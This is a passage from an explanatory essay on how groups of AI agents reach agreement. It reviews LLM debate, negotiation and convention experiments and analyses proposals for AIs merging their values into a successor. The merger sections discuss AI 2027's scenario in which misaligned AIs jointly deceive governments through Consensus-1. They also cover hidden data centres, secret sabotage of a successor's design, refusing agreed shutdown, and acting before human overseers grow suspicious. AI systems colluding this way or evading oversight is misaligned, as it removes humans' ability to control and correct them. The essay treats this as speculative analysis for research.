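Philosophers also dispute how much follows from such cases. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's case for group agents that can't be reduced to their members is invalid. Even if a group believes something that few of its members believe, we may still be able to predict its beliefs from theirs. In the shipping example, anyone who knows the nine votes on the conditions and the rule for combining them can predict the release. This is reassuring for someone worried about AI agents, because an overseer could in principle predict the result too.

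Checking whether later decisions build on the result is a practical way to tell a lasting attitude from a single error. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes such a test for the Supreme Court. It compares how strongly later cases follow reasoning that a majority of the judges supported with how strongly they follow stated premises that only a minority supported. If later cases follow both equally, the court seems to have views of its own. If they follow the majority's reasoning more, talk of the court's views may be shorthand for the views of most judges. An overseer could similarly search the logs of a group of AI agents to see whether the verdict that nobody believed shapes what the group does next.

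### Noticing the mistake and correcting it

The simplest safeguard is to ask every member about the final result before acting on it. A vote on whether to ship would have stopped the product. Comparing the late release with each plan the group had already considered would have restored the original date. Giving every member a veto at each step would also have worked, since A would have refused the first change, but vetoes also block useful changes, as they did for Wentworth and Lorell's pizza committee.

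Looking ahead can also help. Suppose the agents know the order of the votes in advance. C prefers starting with phone users to starting with web users, but it can see that the phone plan will lose to the late release, C's last choice. C therefore votes to keep the web plan, which then beats the late release with the votes of B and C. The web plan is A's last choice, but it is B's favourite, so the result is at least Pareto-optimal.

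The shipping case is harder to repair. If the agents withdraw the product because they all oppose it, they still hold, by majority, that it meets every condition. List and Pettit note that a group can restore consistency by rejecting one of the conditions instead of the conclusion. But each condition has two votes in favor, so A, B and C have no obvious reason to reject one rather than another. Their unanimous refusal is also spurious in Mongin's sense, because each refuses for a reason that the other two think is false.

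A group decision that every member initially rejects can be the better one, and the agents may come to accept it after comparing evidence. Suppose each agent is right about any condition 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and each condition was initially as likely to hold as not. Going by its own judgement, A gives the product a 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 13% chance of meeting all three conditions. Once A counts everyone's votes, which are two to one in favour of each condition, its estimate rises to 0.8³ ≈ 51%. If the agents are right 90% of the time, the estimate rises from 8% to 73%. Whether they should ship then depends on how much worse a bad release is than a delay.

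All these corrections work only if the agents can see the whole decision and have the power to reopen it. Pettit points out that if a group reopens past decisions whenever they become inconvenient, nobody will take its commitments seriously. A pipeline might also collect the votes on stability, security and legality weeks apart and ship as soon as the last one comes in. Nobody would then ask A, B or C about the release itself, and they might not discover that they all opposed it until users already had the product.

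## What do differently trained models do when they have to agree?

Language models get their dispositions from training, not from stipulation like the agents in the examples so far, so only experiments can show how they settle a disagreement. Researchers have had models debate who is to blame in a quarrel, haggle over contracts, and try to converge on a shared word. The models usually reached agreement. Which model prevailed depended a lot on how readily each one changed its answer, which spoke first, and what the prompt said. The Nash solution, which divides the gains according to what each side could get without a deal, mostly doesn't account for these factors.

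### How far the models disagree to begin with

The study of conflicting principles described earlier found large differences between models, but it used requests that the researchers had generated to force a conflict. Other teams have used real quarrels from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers decide who was in the wrong.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, put 1,618 of these disputes to ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen. For each dispute, they compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for the best Claude models, and larger for the others. A mixed panel of the models had a gap of 0.22, smaller than any single model's, so their errors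 must partly cancel out. But the models drew on a narrow range of values in their reasons. The ten most common, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values the models cited, against 35% for people. Models that cite so many of the same values may have less to bargain over than people do.

A model's verdict is also an unreliable guide to what it values. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 disputes to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then changed how each story was told without changing the conflict. Trivial edits, such as different weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of how often the models changed their verdicts when rerun on the same text. Telling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. The form of the prompt mattered most. The same model gave the same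 verdict only 67.6% of the time when two structured prompts differed in where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came first.

### A thousand debates about blame

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate the 1,000 disputes that had most divided the forum's users. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model could blame the person who posted the story, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The two models first answered without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for at most four rounds.

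The models initially differed in whom they blamed. GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of disputes, Claude in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. Gemini blamed the poster in about a third of disputes, far more often than the other two.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
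| Claude, Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The published shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. When the two models disagreed at first and later agreed, they almost always settled on GPT-4.1's initial verdict.

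Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed immediately about as often as a single model agrees with itself when the prompt takes a different form. Some of the disagreement between developers' models may therefore be no more significant than a single model's inconsistency across prompt forms, though the two figures come from different samples.

### Did any pair settle on a new verdict?

The closest equivalent to the staged release would be for both models to agree on a verdict that neither gave in the first round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen don't report how often this happened, but it requires both models to change their verdicts. Given the paper's revision rates, it happened in at most 3.1% of the debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude and at most 0.6% of those between GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

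Claude and Gemini had much more room for compromise because they disagreed at first in about 47% of disputes, and only those disputes went to a second round. Claude changed its verdict in 34.1% of all disputes and Gemini in 33.3%. These add up to 67.4%, which is more than the 47% that went to a second round, so both models must have changed their verdicts in at least 20% of all disputes (or about 17%, if the misprint is in the first-round figure).

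Two models that answer at the same time can swap verdicts, so both changing doesn't guarantee a compromise. But the direction of the changes suggests some compromise. Claude most often switched from blaming the other party to blaming both, and Gemini from blaming the poster to blaming both. If those two changes happened in the same debate, the models compromised on blaming both parties. The published counts list each model's changes separately, so we can't tell how often that happened.

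In one of the published transcripts, all three models debated the case of a man who refused to spend his savings on a trip to Disneyland in Florida, and whose girlfriend said this could end the relationship. Gemini blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT-4.1 blamed nobody. In the third round Gemini switched to a new verdict, blaming both, partly because the man hadn't looked for a middle ground. Neither of the other models followed, and in the fourth round Gemini adopted their verdict.

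### Inertia, conformity and speaking order

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran debates in which the models spoke in turn, so that the second speaker saw the first one's verdict before answering. To compare the two formats, they fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α × (1 if v was the model's own last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ₁n₁ + γ₂n₂

- θ is the model's general leaning towards that verdict, and φ is how strongly the particular dispute invites it.
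- α is inertia, the pull of the model's own previous answer.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are conformity. They measure the pull of verdicts that the model has seen from others, where n₁ counts those from earlier rounds and n₂ those from earlier in the same round.

The probability of each verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. Each coefficient therefore multiplies the odds of a verdict by a fixed factor:

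| | Own last verdict | Another's, from an earlier round | Another's, from this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model would otherwise be equally likely to give either of two verdicts. If it gave one of them in the last round, the chance that it repeats that verdict is 89% for GPT-4.1, 82% for Claude and 74% for Gemini. If instead another model has just given one of them, the chance that it gives the same verdict is 90% for GPT-4.1, 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude. Adding terms to the statistical model changes the sizes of these effects, but the differences between the three AI models mostly remain.

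GPT-4.1 was thus the model most likely to hold its position in one format and the most likely to give way in another. It agreed straight away in nearly 90% of disputes when Claude spoke first. Claude agreed straight away in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first, less often than when neither could see the other's answer. Gemini, speaking second, agreed straight away about 90% of the time with either partner.

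When all three models took turns, almost every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group blamed the other party in over 70% of disputes. That effect disappeared when Claude went second.

### Were the models bargaining?

Each model's influence depended on its tendency to hold its position or give way, and the debate format affected which tendency appeared. GPT-4.1 succeeded in the simultaneous debates, but when the models took turns, it gave way to Claude almost every time. Bargaining theory predicts that an agent with a better outside option, meaning one that loses less if the debate fails, will give less ground. That could explain GPT-4.1's success in the simultaneous debates but not its deference to Claude, because the consequences of failure were the same in both formats. A general advantage for the first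 speaker doesn't explain the results either, because Claude rarely deferred when it spoke second.

The larger problem with treating these debates as bargaining is that the models had nothing to divide. Their instructions were to put finding the correct verdict first, and not to switch to an incorrect one just to reach agreement. A model that changed its verdict may have been treating its partner's opinion as evidence, like the people who drew balls from the urn, rather than making a concession.

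Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told the models that agreement mattered as much as correctness. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, though still less often than either partner. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and Gemini rose from 83% to 93%, but the other two pairs gained only one to three percentage points. Sometimes both models switched to each other's original verdict at the same time, so they still disagreed.

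The models' explanations changed along with their verdicts. Another model labelled up to five values in each explanation. GPT-4.1 cited personal autonomy and honest communication more than its partners did, while Claude and Gemini more often cited empathy and constructive dialogue. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's language about personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

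This may simply be because a model that changes its verdict has to justify the new one, and there are a limited number of reasons to blame the same person. Showing that the models' values had merged would require evidence that Gemini still favours autonomy in later disputes, when GPT-4.1 is not there to argue for it.

### Bargaining over money

Experiments with money come closer to the theory, because each side's gain is a number. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and offers, and each offer specified a quantity and a total payment. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

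The prompts also told both agents how patient each of them was, meaning what fraction of a deal's value it kept after each round of delay. In a classic model of alternating offers, published in 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed why this should matter. An agent that loses little by waiting can hold out for more. If both sides know everything and the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer's share is

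(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S)

where δ_B and δ_S are the fractions that the buyer and seller keep. With 0.9 for the buyer and 0.4 for the seller, the buyer gets 94%. With the numbers swapped, it gets 16%.

When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Rubinstein's theory predicts about 43% for every company's models, averaged over the main experiment's four patience settings and both speaking orders. That figure is only a rough benchmark because the buyer has private knowledge of demand. This knowledge can't explain the differences between companies, since every model played the same game with the same prompts. The differences are good evidence that training affects how agents divide a gain.

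Liang and Xu then matched the companies' strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, against one another. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models changed the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. Gemini kept 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen kept 27% as a seller.

Outside options can't explain this, since they were zero for everyone. Unequal bargaining skill is the closest match in the theory, but Gemini's results suggest that a model's skill depends on its role, so a single number per model wouldn't capture it. General capability doesn't fully explain the results either. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model did slightly better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller in the matches between companies, even though it was a highly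 capable model.

Instructions mattered even more than training. The patience numbers in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced, and a company can set those numbers regardless of what delay actually costs it. Messages also had an effect. When the agents could exchange only figures, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's negotiations with itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

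The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but one side should have rejected some of those deals. The weakest model from each company (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) made deals in which one side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations, although the prompt told them to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest models. Bargaining protects an agent from deals worse than its outside option only if the agent vetoes them, and the weaker models sometimes didn't.

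A contract with several terms lets each agent concede on what it cares about least, as A and B did when they bargained over two decisions at once. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that language-model agents don't reliably make such trades. Agents told what their partner wanted took this into account early and accurately, but their own results didn't reliably improve. They responded to their partner's wishes without consistently asking for what they valued most in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each side valued each term.

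The researchers then required agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. If deals follow opening offers this closely, an observer can't infer the weights in a joint goal from the deal.

In other large experiments that Liang and Xu describe, the agents differed mainly in their instructions or capability. A competition with 182,812 negotiations compared strategies that people had written into prompts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings, and the more capable agents bought for less and sold for more, but both sides used models from one developer.

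### Training a model to reach agreement

Developers could also train models to settle disputes. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to do this. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as one agent assigned to cut costs and another to achieve the highest quality. The model played one role and a frozen copy of it played the other, so the two agents differed in role but not in training.

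The agents had up to seven turns each to find a concrete plan. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had agreed and scored the plan from 0 to 5, with failed talks scoring zero. The trained model became much better at resolving conflicts than a version trained without negotiation, and its general abilities didn't decline.

The score measured how well the plans promoted "Collective Agency", a standard the developers chose that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, not how much either role gained. The prompts also told both agents to promote this standard, so the resulting plans are closer to a blend the developers chose than to a compromise goal the agents reached themselves.

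Scoring every failure as zero may also teach the model that walking away is never better than a deal, whatever its role stands to lose. That could make the model easy to exploit when its partner hasn't learned the same thing, although training against a copy of itself wouldn't reveal this.

### Conventions that no agent preferred at first

Groups of models can also settle on an option that no member initially favoured, without any member making a concession. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few interactions, and its prompt didn't mention the larger group.

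In groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters, all the agents in each group ended up using the same letter. The researchers ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with the 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment did not mix differently trained agents.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when the agents had shown no preference at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, none of the four models had a detectable first preference, but groups favoured M. The researchers traced the cause in Llama-3.1. An agent that failed to match nearly always switched letters, so after two failures it had usually tried both. After playing M and then Q, it went back to M 85% of the time, but after playing Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M about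 56% of the time. Agents that used M then matched more often, which made M even more popular.

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. That is true of the agents' first choices, but each agent's reactions to failure were biased from the start. Testing an agent on a range of histories could reveal this bias, which doesn't show when the agent's memory is empty. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* supports this reading. The 2026 study replaced live models with decision rules extracted from four language models, and the rules closely reproduced the behavior of groups of real models. An overseer who knew how individual agents respond to each history could therefore have predicted the group's preference.

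Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that a minority could overturn a convention when they added agents that always used the rival letter. For Llama-3-70B, a minority of about 2% was enough to convert a group from its weaker convention. Llama-2, at the other extreme, needed 67%, a majority. In groups of Llama-3.1, the weaker convention collapsed even without these added agents.

The committed agents gained influence by refusing to change their positions, as GPT-4.1 did in the simultaneous debates. But nobody in the naming game lost anything by giving way, because both letters were worth the same to everyone. A and B's problem is harder because they want different releases.

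### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments combines differently trained agents, aims that come from their training, and outside options that the researchers vary. The debates used different models but gave them no stake in the verdict. Liang and Xu gave different models a stake, but it came from the prompt, and the outside options stayed at zero. So neither experiment tests the theory's main prediction, that an agent which can do better alone gets more weight. Liang and Xu's strongest negotiators were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the debates used older models, so the results may not hold for late-2026 models.

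The experiments also stop once the agents agree, so they can't show whether a pair has made a single deal or adopted a standing rule. Researchers could test this by offering the pair a new option afterwards, as in the overnight release example.

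## How could AI systems merge their values, and could trained neural networks do it?

In a merger, the agents would write their compromise into a new AI system, a merged successor, and let it replace them. This would go further than any of the agreements in these experiments. The case for mergers consists of informal arguments, some simple mathematics and a work of fiction. Research on current neural networks is only indirectly relevant.

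### From a mailing list to a forecast

In July 2008, Dai compared trading with merging and said one advantage of merging was that a new AI is easier to check than an old one. An AI can show its partner one program while running another, but if two AIs build a third together, each can watch what goes into it. Dai thought this might lead any society of AIs to merge until only one was left.

Tim Freeman, another contributor to the same mailing list, proposed that AIs could jointly build a machine they all trust. Later forum discussions turned the idea into a game. Two players each submit a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program. The players can then hand their resources to the machine, which plays a prisoner's dilemma for them, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual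 defection.

Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Both submit a program that cooperates if everyone has handed over their resources and defects otherwise. If both hand over their resources, each gets 3. A player who holds back faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither gains by cheating, but only because the game assumes a construction service that both players trust.

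In a 2018 essay, *The Hour I First Believed*, the writer Scott Alexander imagined a human-built AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks destruction, both spend resources on weapons, and the winner may be too weak to resist a third party. Alexander suggested that they could instead make a deal, known as a value handshake, to merge into one AI that holds both sets of values, weighted by each AI's strength. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, the new AI aims for a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

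AI 2027, a forecast written as fiction and published in April 2025, includes a merger in one of its two endings. An American company's AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, both have goals that their developers didn't intend. By 2029 the two countries have built up enormous arsenals, and the AIs propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. The governments believe it will want both countries to flourish, but it actually carries out a compromise that the two AIs made to avoid fighting each other.

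AI 2027 compares writing this stage of the story to guessing the chess moves of a much better player. It also leaves out the terms of the deal. The main text's description of the rebuilt Earth mentions only the drives of Agent-4, the system that Agent-5 was built to serve, so it's unclear what DeepCent-2 got. The story illustrates a possible merger but isn't evidence that one would happen.

### Mixing values in proportion to strength

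A "60–40 mix" could mean that the successor's utility function gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, or that it makes the two products in that ratio. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose each AI's utility is the share of all resources that goes to its own product, and every resource suits both products equally well. If x is the share for paperclips, the weighted sum is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

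This is highest when x is 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would get nothing from this merger but would have a 40% chance of winning a war, so it would refuse.

Aiming for the ratio itself avoids this problem, but the AIs don't need to merge to get that result. They could divide the resources 60 to 40 and act separately. They could also hold a lottery that gives the paperclip AI a 60% chance of getting everything, which on average is worth as much to each AI as the split.

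The AIs' shares also aren't directly proportional to their strength. If a war would destroy a quarter of the resources, the AIs can expect 45% and 30% of the original total from fighting. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both then divide the resources 57.5% to 42.5%, because the stronger side would lose more by fighting.

A merger is more useful when resources differ in what they can best produce. Suppose one region can produce 10 paperclips or 5 thumbtacks, and another can produce 5 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If the AIs divide each region 60 to 40, they make 9 paperclips and 6 thumbtacks. A successor that maximises the sum of paperclips and thumbtacks, weighted 60:40, uses each region for the product it makes best and makes 10 of each. Alexander gave this as an advantage of merging, though he noted that the AIs could also get it by trading.

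The gain is larger when one product serves both goals. Suppose the AIs discover a hybrid object that is worth 0.8 to each of them per unit of resources. The weighted sum is 0.8 for hybrids and 0.6 for paperclips, so the successor makes hybrids and both AIs get 0.8. If they divide the resources 60 to 40 instead and agree to make hybrids, each is tempted to cheat:

| Worth to paperclip AI, thumbtack AI | Thumbtack AI makes hybrids | Thumbtack AI makes thumbtacks |
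|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI makes hybrids | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.48, 0.88 |
| Paperclip AI makes paperclips | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI does better by making its own product, whatever the other does, so without enforcement they end up with 0.60 and 0.40. A merged successor has no reason to break the deal, because it values both products wherever it makes them. The best argument for merging is therefore that it enforces deals that would otherwise break down.

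Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case where two AIs would not merge if their successor maximised a weighted sum of their utilities. A paperclip AI and a staple AI each get 1 point if at least 60% of the universe becomes their product, and nothing otherwise, so they can't both succeed. Suppose that, given all the resources, the paperclip goal has a 55% chance of success and the staple goal 50%. A successor that weights the goals equally would always pursue paperclips, so the staple AI refuses to merge. Both AIs might accept a coin toss between the goals, but a successor that maximises expected utility would never toss the coin, because pursuing paperclips directly has a higher expected score. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one, in the same sense that the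 mother in Machina's example is irrational for preferring to draw lots over giving the present to either child.

The AIs could avoid this problem by tossing the coin first and then building an ordinary maximiser with the winner's goal. In a more general version proposed on a forum, the AIs bargain over the probabilities of different weights and then draw the weights at random. The successor then has entirely standard preferences. However, an AI that loses the draw has no reason to help build the successor unless something already binds it to the deal.

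Dai's original proposal averaged the AIs' beliefs as well as their utilities, and the second post gives an example where this also fails. Two AIs find a safe and can try a combination for $1. Each values the contents at 3 points and the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from trying its own guess. A successor with averaged beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 points from trying it, less than the dollar is worth, so it would try neither. Both AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge. Critch and Russell's rule, published nine years later, avoids the problem by pairing each party's beliefs with its own utilities.

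### Building the successor and handing over

Forum writers have described a merger in four steps:

1. The AIs bargain over the design of the successor.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
4. The original AIs shut down.

The third step is the most dangerous if it happens all at once, because a side that hands over everything is defenceless if the other keeps its resources. According to AI 2027, replacing the old AIs in stages removes the need for trust. For example, a side that defected when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its rival's.

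If each side starts with 100 units of infrastructure, a side that defects when 30% has been replaced has 70 units left against a combined 130. At 50%, it would have 50 against 150. The deterrent is weak early on, since a side that defects at 5% has 95 units against 105, but at that point it has also gained little from the rival's cooperation. Some forum writers worried that one side might refuse to shut down at the agreed moment. Staging helps here too, because with 95% of the replacement complete, that side would have 5 units against 195.

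Hidden data centres are a more serious problem, and AI 2027 acknowledges that both sides can easily keep some in reserve. In the story, the treaty obliges the new AI to find and expose them once it runs on most of a country's infrastructure, which makes hiding them risky but not impossible.

The arithmetic also changes if the sides are unequal. Suppose the stronger side starts with 300 units and the weaker with 100. If the stronger side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has 210 units against a combined 190 for the weaker side and the replacement, so it may still win. It could also have won at the start, and the terms of a fair deal would reflect that. But the weaker side can't rely on staging to enforce those terms until the replacement is more than a third complete.

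This argument holds only if the successor is loyal to the deal. If one side has secretly designed the successor to serve it, every replacement strengthens that side. At 30% replacement, it controls its own 100 units and 30 of its rival's, against the rival's remaining 70. The odds that were supposed to deter a defector now favour a saboteur. Staging therefore protects each side from a partner that pulls out, but makes a flaw in the successor's design more dangerous.

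Gatlen, a forum commentator, thinks the merger in AI 2027 would probably fail because DeepCent-2 would struggle to tell whether the more capable Agent-5 was deceiving it about the design. DeepCent-2 might demand better terms to cover the risk, and Agent-5 might find them unacceptable. Economists describe the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for both, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Checking the design also takes time, during which human overseers might become suspicious or someone might build a more capable AI. The risk of a more capable AI is more pressing in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where the leading company has two rivals only a month behind.

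Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer to delete one of themselves at random. Suppose a fight would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 10% chance, and would otherwise destroy both. A lottery that keeps Agent-5 with 80% probability and DeepCent-2 with 20% would double each side's chance of survival. The AIs also wouldn't have to combine their values, since the survivor keeps its own. But the loser would learn the result while it still controlled all of its infrastructure, so it would have a strong reason to resist. Gatlen accepts that the AIs would need some way to guarantee the deletion, and that no stronger third party exists to do it.

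### Can agents merge without explicit utility functions?

The paperclip AI's goal can be written as one line of algebra. But a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, and none of them specifies its goal. Forum critics of Dai's proposal argued that saying such systems could merge their utility functions is little better than saying people could.

Dai replied that self-improving AIs would probably end up with explicit values anyway, because explicit values are harder for others to manipulate and make cooperation easier. Dai also argued that AIs don't need explicit utility functions to merge. They could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise, somewhat as two people might have a child and raise it together, but with far more control over the result. Dai added that AIs with simple goals would find this easier, which would give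 a paperclip maximiser an advantage over an AI with more complicated values.

The second reply seems right within limits. An agent can judge a draft successor without writing down its own goal by looking at what the draft would do in many situations and objecting to the choices it dislikes. The agents could keep revising the draft until neither objected. This would work only if each agent's objections were consistent enough to point towards some goal.

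In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 has a collection of conflicting drives and can't tell which of them are its real goals. When it designs Agent-5, it avoids the question by giving Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. Two merging AIs would find it harder to put off the question, because their successor might get conflicting answers from the two originals, and the plan is to shut both of them down.

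The strongest evidence that present models have consistent goals comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. A utility function fitted the choices surprisingly well, and the fit was better for larger models. If this is right, someone could in principle merge two models' values by fitting a utility function to each model, putting the two functions on a common scale and averaging them.

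Other experiments suggest that such a function would miss a lot. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted functions didn't predict how hard models worked, and the choices in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment shifted when a plainly worse option appeared. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with the question's format. An agent that prefers one option in a list and another in a conversation has no single ranking to negotiate from.

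These results don't quite contradict one another, since a model can choose consistently when every question has the same form and less consistently when the form changes. But a merger needs more than consistency in one format, because the successor will face situations that look nothing like a questionnaire. The successor would also search for the outcomes with the highest scores, which will tend to include those the fitted function overrates. A function that is right about nearly all ordinary choices could therefore be wrong about most of the outcomes a powerful successor would pick.

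Researchers might instead find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and combine those parts. Dai also suggested this, arguing that if some AIs' values are easy to separate from the rest of the network, those AIs will be able to merge and may outcompete the others. Gatlen thinks a model's values are spread throughout its architecture and may be impractical to extract. He estimates a chance of about 90% that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy, but labels such figures as intuition.

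### What averaging networks achieves

Engineers can already combine two trained networks in a crude way, by averaging their parameters. (They usually call the parameters "weights", but here a weight is an agent's share in the joint goal.) Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model and fine-tunes one to reward speed and the other to reward reliability. If a and b are the changes that fine-tuning makes to each copy's parameters, the blend is

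original parameters + w × a + (1 − w) × b

Where the changes are small, their effects on the network's behaviour roughly add up, so the blend behaves partly like each copy.

Ramé and colleagues tested this in *Rewarded soups* (2023). They fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model on different rewards, for tasks such as summarising text and captioning images, and then averaged the copies' parameters. The averaged models offered good trade-offs between the rewards, and changing the mixing weight w shifted the balance smoothly from one reward to the other without further training.

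The method depends on the copies having the same starting model. Here is a small example of what can go wrong otherwise. Two networks each score a release by its benefit minus its risk, using two internal units:

| | Unit 1 reads | Unit 1 counts as | Unit 2 reads | Unit 2 counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Benefit | +1 | Risk | −1 |
| Network B | Risk | −1 | Benefit | +1 |
| Average | Half of each | 0 | Half of each | 0 |

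The two networks agree on the score of every release, but averaging their weights produces a network that scores every release zero. The order of the units doesn't affect what a network does, and nothing makes separate training runs produce the same order. Fine-tuned copies of one model don't have this problem because they inherit its order.

Reordering one network's units to match the other's can help when averaging their parameters. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth and colleagues did this successfully for some separately trained image classifiers. The networks must have the same shape, but models from different companies usually have different numbers and sizes of layers, so their parameters can't be paired up. Averaging could combine two companies' versions of the same open model, but not a Claude model with a GPT model.

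Even with a common starting model, averaging isn't the best way to combine two rewards. Fine-tuning usually rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. Under the standard penalty, the ideal result gives an answer y the probability

P_A(y) ∝ P₀(y) × e^(r_A(y)/β)

where P₀ is the original model's probability, r_A is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If B has the same form with its own reward, then multiplying the two models' probabilities, raised to the powers w and 1 − w, gives

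P₀(y) × e^((w × r_A(y) + (1 − w) × r_B(y))/β)

This is exactly what fine-tuning on the weighted sum of the rewards would ideally produce.

The running example shows the effect. Take the original scores as rewards, let the original model choose each release equally often, and set β to 5:

| | Fast | Staged | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| B alone | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| Average of their probabilities | 34% | 33% | 34% |
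| Product, with equal weights | 29% | 43% | 29% |

Averaging the two models' probabilities gives the same result as picking one model at random and sampling its choice. Multiplying the probabilities makes the staged release the most likely choice, although it isn't the most likely choice under either model alone. So two trained networks can produce a compromise without bargaining.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi et al., 2024) used this approach to generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With three objectives weighted equally, it achieved 12.8% more reward overall than merging parameters. The paper also proved that merging parameters can fall short even in natural settings. But the method still relies on a common original model, and all the fine-tuned models have to keep running. It's closer to a joint venture than to a merged successor,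 because either owner could withdraw its model.

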